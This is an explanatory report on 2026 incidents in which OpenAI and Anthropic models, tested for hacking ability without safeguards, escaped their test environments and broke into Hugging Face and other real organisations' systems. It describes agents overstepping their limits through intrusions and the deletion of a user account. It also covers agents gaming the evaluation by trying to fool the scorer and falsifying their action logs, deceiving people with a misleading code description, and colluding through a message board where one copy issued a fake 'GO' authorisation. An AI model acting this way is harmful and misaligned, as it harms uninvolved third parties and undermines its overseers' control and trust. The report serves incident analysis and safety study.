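# The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models and the White House AI review meeting of August 2026

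## How AI companies test models for hacking ability, and the events of 2026 in order

In 2026, AI models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. The companies, or outside testers working with them, were measuring how well the models could hack, and the models went beyond the machines set aside for the tests. OpenAI disclosed its first case on July 21, and Anthropic disclosed three on July 30. On August 4, White House staff met AI companies to go over a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews advanced models before release. The framework concentrates on hacking, but the closeness of the dates does not establish that the intrusions were the reason.

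### What the tests measure

In every one of these cases the model was working as an AI agent. An agent receives a goal and pursues it over many steps using software tools, without a person directing each step, whereas a chatbot answers one message at a time. The agent issues a command, reads what the computer returns, and uses that to choose the next command. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one involved more than 2,000 actions.

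A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can attack computer systems. Developers run these evaluations before release, partly to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. In some tests, the model must find flaws in software. OpenAI was running a different kind, called ExploitGym, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. ExploitGym gives the model a reported flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and the model must turn it into a working attack. The best model in the May paper that introduced ExploitGym solved 157 of its 898 problems, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

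The most common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. Testers hide a piece of secret information, called the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

In a hypothetical test, testers invent a haulage company, Brindle Freight, and build five machines to represent its office network. They place the agent on one machine, in the role of a junior employee, and instruct it to find the code stored on the payroll server. The agent lists the machines it can reach, finds a forgotten web page on one of them, tries the manufacturer's default password and gets in. There it finds login details for the payroll server and uses them to read the code. The code is a long random string that the agent could not have guessed, so submitting it proves that the break-in worked, and the testers don't have to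 judge how clever the attack was.

The testers in this example never told the agent how to get in, and real exercises are just as open. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its prompts did not prescribe a method or limit where the model could look for the flag.

Scores on such exercises have risen quickly. Parameter reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in November 2025, up from 27% for GPT-5 about three months earlier. Developers learn little from an exercise that most new models solve, which is one reason they build longer and more realistic ones.

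A weak password was enough to break into Brindle Freight. Breaking into a better-defended target may require a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when an attacker exploits it and so has had no days to fix. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models used a zero-day to get out of their test environment. Anthropic's models didn't need one because they already had a route to the internet.

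### Why testers remove safeguards and imitate real companies

Released models come with cyber safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block hacking requests. These safeguards would stop a capture-the-flag exercise early. When Anthropic ran the classifiers from three of its released models over the records of its main incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the instructions described an attack. A test with the classifiers on would measure the classifiers, but developers want to know what the underlying model could do, including for an attacker who had found a way around them.

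Switching off the filters leaves a model's own training in place. Anthropic said the models in its July disclosure still had their safety training and were not the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes tests. OpenAI described its models as having "reduced cyber refusals", which may mean that the models themselves refused fewer requests. The two companies' models may therefore have differed in how readily they refused requests, which would make the incidents harder to compare.

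Testers imitate real companies because a model that can break into a toy network may not be able to break into a real one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that mimic real systems. Irregular, a security firm that builds evaluations for several leading AI developers, designed one exercise around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from its production database, the live database the business runs on. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular invents a company name for each such scenario and normally checks that no real company or website already has it.

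The more realistic a simulated test environment is, the harder it is for an agent to tell from appearances whether a system is part of the exercise. Anthropic defended its models on this ground in July, arguing that a target's realistic appearance was not in itself clear evidence that it was outside the simulation.

When a model's filters are off and it has been told to attack, the barriers around the test environment are the main protection for everyone outside it. This is the chief reason for keeping the environment off the internet. Another is to prevent cheating, since the answers to a published test may be online. Complete isolation is awkward, though, because agents need to install software packages. ExploitGym, as Willison noted, blocked every outside address except a short list needed for installing software. OpenAI ran a go-between server inside its own network that fetched packages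 from public collections, so that agents would not contact those collections directly.

Some testers want models to have internet access during tests. AISI left it on so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's, and Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet too. They are right about measurement, but the people whose systems the agents can reach never agreed to take part. In its *Incident Report*, AISI conceded that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

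Developers bring in outside firms to test their models. Anthropic said that these partners offer more diverse scenarios than it could build alone and assess its models independently. Irregular, one such firm, described running at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Outside testing also divides knowledge of the set-up between two companies. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment did, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding between the two firms. OpenAI and Meta have also reported that their models reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

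Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It did not publish the number of incidents or simulations, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

### How investigators study a run afterwards

To find runs that had gone wrong, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of runs, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The wider search found no other incident of similar severity.

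Investigators then read the transcripts, which record the model's commands and the reasoning it writes out between actions, known as its chain of thought. They can see whether the model wrote that it thought a server was part of the exercise, or wrote that the server looked real and attacked it anyway. Anthropic calls reading transcripts its primary method.

A model's written reasoning is still imperfect evidence of what it believed. Models do not always write down everything that affects their next action, and what they do write may justify a step they would have taken anyway. Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for when a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It is also philosophically unclear what it means for a model to hold a belief at all, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about it.

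On July 30 Anthropic wrote that Claude had treated real systems as targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. On September 9 the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

Investigators can also question a model about a run. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a message from a human, and record the model's reply. The message might be a question about whether the model is connected to the real internet, for example. The replies depend on how the message is worded. Claude Mythos 5, one of the Anthropic models involved, acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one set of questions, and in 27% when investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

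Resampling depends less on what a model reports about itself. Investigators rerun the model from a chosen point in the recorded run, often after editing the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Suppose the agent in the Brindle Freight exercise strays onto the internet and, at action 200, begins to attack a stranger's server. The investigators take the record up to action 199 and have the model continue from there a hundred times. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, the share of continuations that attack the server indicates whether the recorded run was typical or a fluke. The investigators then add a notice to the server's last reply, stating that outsiders have no permission to enter, and run another hundred. If 70 continuations attack without the notice and 10 attack with it, the notice changed the model's behaviour. If 70 attack in both conditions,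 the lack of permission did not deter the model, regardless of what it wrote about permission.

The method has weaknesses. In longer reruns, a second Claude model simulates the outside systems, and its responses may differ from those of the real systems. The model being tested also sees everything in the record before the cut, including its own earlier attacks, and may continue partly for that reason. Another AI model usually grades the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand. Differences between edited and unedited reruns are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

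Anthropic nevertheless places most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a weak reason, since both methods assume that the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, and those assumptions are in doubt. Resampling gives better evidence about what would have stopped a model. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but it regards their results as weak evidence. No method has yet established what a model believed. AISI, investigating its own incident, could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

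### Three things that people call a breach

News coverage has used the word "breach" for events with little in common. This report covers intrusions, in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system during a test. People can also use a model to attack others. According to Parameter, attackers with possible links to the Chinese state exploited Anthropic's Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Outsiders can also gain access to a model. According to the forum post *The Mythos breach has no AI in it*, Anthropic was investigating such access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to about forty partners.

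### Dates, January to September 2026

Several of the intrusions have no published date. Anthropic said only that the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July dated back to April, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, so all three happened between April and July 23. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) uses the disclosure date as a placeholder for when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The unreleased Claude model probably made its intrusion in June, because a published fragment of its written reasoning refers to June 2026 as the date shown in its environment. OpenAI (2026) did not date the run in which one of its models exploited a real website during an Irregular test, but Irregular told the company about it on July 29. Irregular's own account does not give the missing dates, an omission that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist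 at the University of Surrey, criticised in The Record.

The Hugging Face intrusion has two disclosure dates because Hugging Face announced it before its staff knew whose model was responsible. In the table, the June order is President Trump's executive order calling for the review framework, and the August meeting is the White House meeting with AI companies. Some intrusions came before the June order, but all the public disclosures came after it.

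| Event | When it happened (2026) | When it became public (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September 9, from Anthropic |
| Intrusion by Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July 23 | July 30, from Anthropic |
| Malicious package and intrusion by Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 23 | July 30, from Anthropic |
| Use of exposed Hugging Face user credentials by OpenAI models | May 13 and May 26 | After July 29, in a technical report from OpenAI |
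| **June order** | June 2 | June 2 |
| Intrusion by an unreleased Claude model | Probably June | July 30, from Anthropic |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI models | Internet reached July 8; Hugging Face compromised July 11 to 13 | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| Actions against outside people and systems by Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | July 25 to 28 | August 4, from AISI |
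| Intrusion by an OpenAI model in an Irregular test | By July 29 | August 4, from OpenAI |
| **August meeting** | August 4 | August 4 |

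## OpenAI's test models break into Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented case in the table. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published several accounts, and OpenAI let two outside research groups read the agents' records. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI's version also grew more serious between July 21 and August 26. The case prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and members of Congress have cited it in bills.

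Two OpenAI models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to the public but ran without its usual cyber safeguards in these tests. The other was a research model of comparable size, used by only a small number of OpenAI staff, that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Each attempt at a test task is a separate agent, so one model can run as thousands of agents at once. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

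### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning one into an attack often takes much more work. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 involving ordinary programs, 185 involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and 193 involving the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must build an attack that runs commands with privileges the agent should not have.

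An attempt must pass two checks. First, the agent must retrieve a flag from a place that only a working attack can reach. Then a second AI model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the attack used the assigned flaw. An agent that finds an easier way in or copies a published attack has not shown the ability being tested.

OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, but the company ran its own version of the test on its own machines, without involving the maintainers. That version left out the second check. The agents worked on the mistaken assumption that the check was still there, which explains much of what they did in July.

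OpenAI also gave its agents far more time. In the May paper, each attempt lasted at most two hours, and GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks. In July, some agents had budgets large enough to work for days, including on impossible tasks. METR reported that the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct flag for 198 tasks, or 22% of the total. If that estimate is right, the models had found correct flags for at least some impossible tasks. They must have got those flags in some unintended way, and a test without the second check would have counted them as successes.

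### From the test environment to Hugging Face

On the evening of July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Each was supposed to have no connection to the internet or to the other agents. The agents got out through a zero-day vulnerability in third-party software that OpenAI ran inside its network, and reached an outside website on July 8.

Late that day an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal server, so it left a request for help where they could see it, and others replied. Three hours later 53 agents had posted on what METR calls the message board, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The board let them divide up work and share discoveries, so a credential that one agent found became available to all.

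On July 9 agents took control of a Modal customer's application, which hosted CyberGym, a related test of hacking ability. Modal is a cloud computing service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent looked in the application for a solution to its ExploitGym task and found nothing helpful. The agents launched their later attacks from the application, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network.

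The agents had also inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from initial access to one server to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed as a single system). METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack.

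Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not determine why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents took much more, including Hugging Face's source code, until the company shut them out on July 13.

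### What the agents reached and took

Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that the company's services used. The company had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers.

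A fuller timeline followed in late July. Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

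Press reports differ on how long the attack lasted. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gave roughly four and a half days, which covers every recovered action, including the preparations on Modal. The Decoder gave two and a half days, which matches the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

The timeline also showed that the agents never reached the main database behind Hugging Face's site, because network restrictions blocked their attempts to connect. This corrected OpenAI's July 21 statement that its models had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". The agents did get into a separate internal database that held the five datasets, as SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explained.

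In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI described the intrusion in far more detail than the first notice had. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They held credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. They also changed one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposal was closed before any of it reached the live service.

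Agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face so that other agents could collect it, and they encrypted only part of it. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent put rows from a private dataset into a public one. The largest item OpenAI reported was a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account.

Hugging Face's statement about customer content may still be right, because the source code and production credentials belonged to the company. The July 16 notice also disclosed that the intruders took cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters, but it did not disclose that they gained administrator-level access there.

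On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that, during the attack, its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The models used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the remaining two. OpenAI mentioned a few more accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations.

The later report names only Modal and refers to a second service as "Organization 1". OpenAI quoted Modal as confirming that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The victim there was a Modal customer whose application had accepted requests without requiring a password or other proof of identity.

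### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself through a combination of security alerts, which its monitoring system sorts using language models. The company closed the route the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. Four days after the notice, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the break-in only to an AI agent system.

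In a July 21 post, OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The dates in OpenAI's August report show that it did not catch the break-in independently, though the July post could easily be read as claiming that it did.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this enquiry to July 16. On July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own research systems. The activity came from later test runs, and at first nobody connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion.

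The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and it said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. So OpenAI learned that its models were responsible while cleaning up after a different intrusion, 12 days after the models first reached the internet. The Decoder noted that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

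### Commercial models would not help with the investigation

Hugging Face wanted AI help to read the 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading models through their developers' paid services, which meant submitting large amounts of the attackers' commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

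Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider's filter applies. Hugging Face said using the model let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems.

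OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for a test. Before Hugging Face knew who was behind the attack, it guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated. Its complaint about the imbalance still holds, because the intruding agents were free of the filters that obstructed Hugging Face. The company did not name the providers, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them would have blocked the work. It stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

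The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol also interfered with METR's analysis of the agents' records at OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave METR access to the model without them. By July 21 OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work, but Hugging Face had already turned to GLM-5.2.

### How OpenAI's account changed

| Date (2026) | Publisher | What was new |
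|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in; model and operator unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, including a "pre-release model" |
| Late July | Hugging Face, reproduced by Schneier | About 17,600 actions; five customer datasets accessed |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The second model was a research prototype never meant for release; four accounts on other services |
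| July 29 | OpenAI | The security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research were helping with the review |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Warning signs since May; the full extent of the damage at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems |

Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on July 23 because the investigation was still under way. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-spreading program that also began as an experiment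 and got loose.

OpenAI's change to its description of the second model matters because "pre-release" suggested that customers might soon be using it. On July 28 the company said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That remained true, but it left out that on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model had regained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but differed in the later stages of its training.

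Agents gained full administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. In July, OpenAI mentioned its models' movement through the research network only as a step toward getting out of it. The company disclosed more at the Black Hat security conference and then gave a full account in August. It said the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

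The August report describes warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in the weeks before the attack. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the internal server. One asked others to upload a missing file. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

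The agents' traffic brought the server down on July 4. Investigators found that agents had taken it over, so OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the known route to administrator rights. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within hours.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. According to the company's own chronology, however, on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The agents had already tried to get out before they used a new flaw to do so in July. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

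### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, and OpenAI said much the same on July 21. METR and Redwood Research reached a different conclusion after reading far more of the agents' reasoning. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board.

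*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had little need for stolen answers, because within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym that let them work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second model to examine their records and reject a flag obtained that way. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool that check. Many entered Hugging Face hoping to find records of other models' attempts, which might show how the scoring worked.

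OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR pointed out that the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI came to the same conclusion in August, writing that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

METR's explanation is better supported because METR could follow the agents' written reasoning from the first message on the board, while Hugging Face had to infer their purpose from what they did on its systems. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but here it fits the agents' behaviour, since they kept attacking long after they had the flags. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

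Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. No human had authorised anything, and the agent that posted "GO" was another copy of an OpenAI model with no more authority than the first.

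A small minority of agents refused. One wrote that the others were "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part, and OpenAI reports that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly.

The agents also did a lot of work for one another. One agent with a large budget left handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks but might help the group find a way around the scorer. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others that were near the end of their budgets to take part.

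At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. In the reasoning METR read, agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer but not people. METR could not rule out more skilful tampering it had missed.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. This is good evidence that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but it does not show that they were honest or careful in general. When one agent proposed its change to Hugging Face's private code, it attached an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description, which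 METR called straightforwardly deceptive.

OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in the research model's training. Cheating had become more common over the training runs, and the model had sometimes received a reward for it. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

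The transcripts were too long for METR's three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI had shut down the research model, so they could not rerun it to see what would have changed its behaviour. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but no other payment. It could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR said that, apart from omissions the report points out, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

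### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked new ones the next day. Its responders deleted 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By July 25 the company had halted all work with the research model and models derived from it, and it put the model's parameters into restricted storage. It also reported the software flaws to JFrog, which makes the package server. JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026).

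OpenAI now requires high-risk model code in its test environment to run inside isolated virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, so that one undiscovered flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. It is also building tools to shut down evaluations quickly across the company.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The monitors had not covered the July tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules also set out who must respond to signs of misbehaviour and who can approve a restart.

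OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It wants agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. Graders will more often assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded.

As evidence that such measures would have helped, OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they should be good at catching it. An earlier alert also might not have led staff to stop the test. On June 27 they had received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than better detection does.

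In the other result, agents running with ChatGPT's instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. If this result holds up, the bare set-up of the July tests greatly increased the danger. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover checking its remedies.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its August 26 report called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the report was published.

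## Intrusions by Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased Claude model

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that anything was wrong. Anthropic found three intrusions by the following day and a fourth weeks later. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In each of the other three, a Claude model could not reach or compromise the machine it was meant to attack, searched elsewhere, and broke into a real organisation's systems.

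### How Anthropic found the runs

Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search the records. As a result, it wrongly stated in July that the earliest incidents dated to April.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as the first. It included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the in-house group that tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, the logs of helper agents launched by other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. The search found the four incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have caught others like them.

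Anthropic reported no further case "of similar or worse severity", but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on August 31, describes less severe ones found in a separate check of recent internal tests. Models had used several misconfigurations in the company's own test environments but had not compromised any system outside them.

The intrusions went unnoticed for months because there was little monitoring. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it checked tests run by outside firms least. Irregular argued that such cases are hard to spot. They usually happened hundreds of turns into a run, and a monitor that looks for attacks will flag almost everything in a hacking test. But Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security firm TrustedSec, told The Record that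 monitoring of this kind was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

### The open route to the internet

All four incidents happened in Irregular's test environments, where the machines were online although Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were not. The incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding, but neither it nor Irregular has explained who was responsible for it.

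The false statement probably did some harm itself, because a model with no reason to expect internet access might treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic accepted that Claude might have behaved differently when it reached real systems if the prompt had acknowledged the internet connection.

The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular wrote that in the test with the real company's name, the instructions included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Both accounts can be true, because the agent in the Brindle Freight exercise might know the payroll server's address and still have no rule against trying other companies' servers. But Irregular's detail counts against the model, because it means the model knew where its target was and went elsewhere.

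A spokesperson for Irregular called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September the firm extended that description to a case at Google (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The description fits the open internet connection, but Irregular's narrower claim that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario is harder to accept. Anthropic's three July cases used three different scenarios, and the January case used another.

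Anthropic found that the early Opus 4.6 got out in January by the same route as the unreleased research model. The fault was therefore still unfixed when the research model ran, probably in June.

### Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the wrong name

Opus 4.7 had to find a flag, which was the name of one user of a chat application. The application belonged to a company that Irregular had invented, but a real company with a live website had almost the same name.

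Irregular's usual check for such overlaps missed this one. The firm attributed the failure to "human oversight", but also said that the real site was not widely known and that new sites can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward told The Record that these were three different causes and that Irregular had not identified which one applied. He also objected that re-checking names before each run, one of Irregular's remedies, would help only if the site had appeared after the test was designed. That objection is a little harsh, since a repeated check could also catch a name that staff missed the first time.

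Anthropic studied one of the four runs in depth, the one with the most aggressive actions. The model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the invented company and found the real one. Within about 25 actions it was downloading the email addresses of all the users, 433 by its count. It then read user records, found stored secrets, deleted a user account and downloaded users' chat histories. After about 150 actions the company's server stopped responding, and the model lost access. Anthropic did not report whether the attack had caused the failure.

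According to Irregular, the site lacked several common protections, and most leading models could easily exploit it. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. That suspicion is reasonable because models from other developers attacked the same site in Irregular's tests.

#### The harm, as told in July and in September

In July, Anthropic reported that the four runs had extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It called this the most serious impact of the three cases. The September report also covered the bulk download of email addresses, the chat histories and the deleted account.

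The 433 users may well be the "several hundred rows", in which case the number of records exposed did not grow. But readers of the July post could conclude that Claude had only seen and copied things, when it had also destroyed something belonging to a real person or company. Chat histories are also more sensitive than "rows of production data" suggests. Anthropic did not explain why it had left these details out, though it had written the July post within a week of finding the runs.

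#### What would have stopped it

A few actions after finding the company's site, Opus 4.7 wrote that this was a real website. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Where it gave a reason for continuing, it wrote that the company must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise's network.

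Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and questioned the model. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. When asked what the system was, it assigned an average probability of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. When investigators asked who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it had no such permission.

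The model could work out that it lacked permission, but it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. Investigators then resampled the run with different evidence added to see what would make it hold back.

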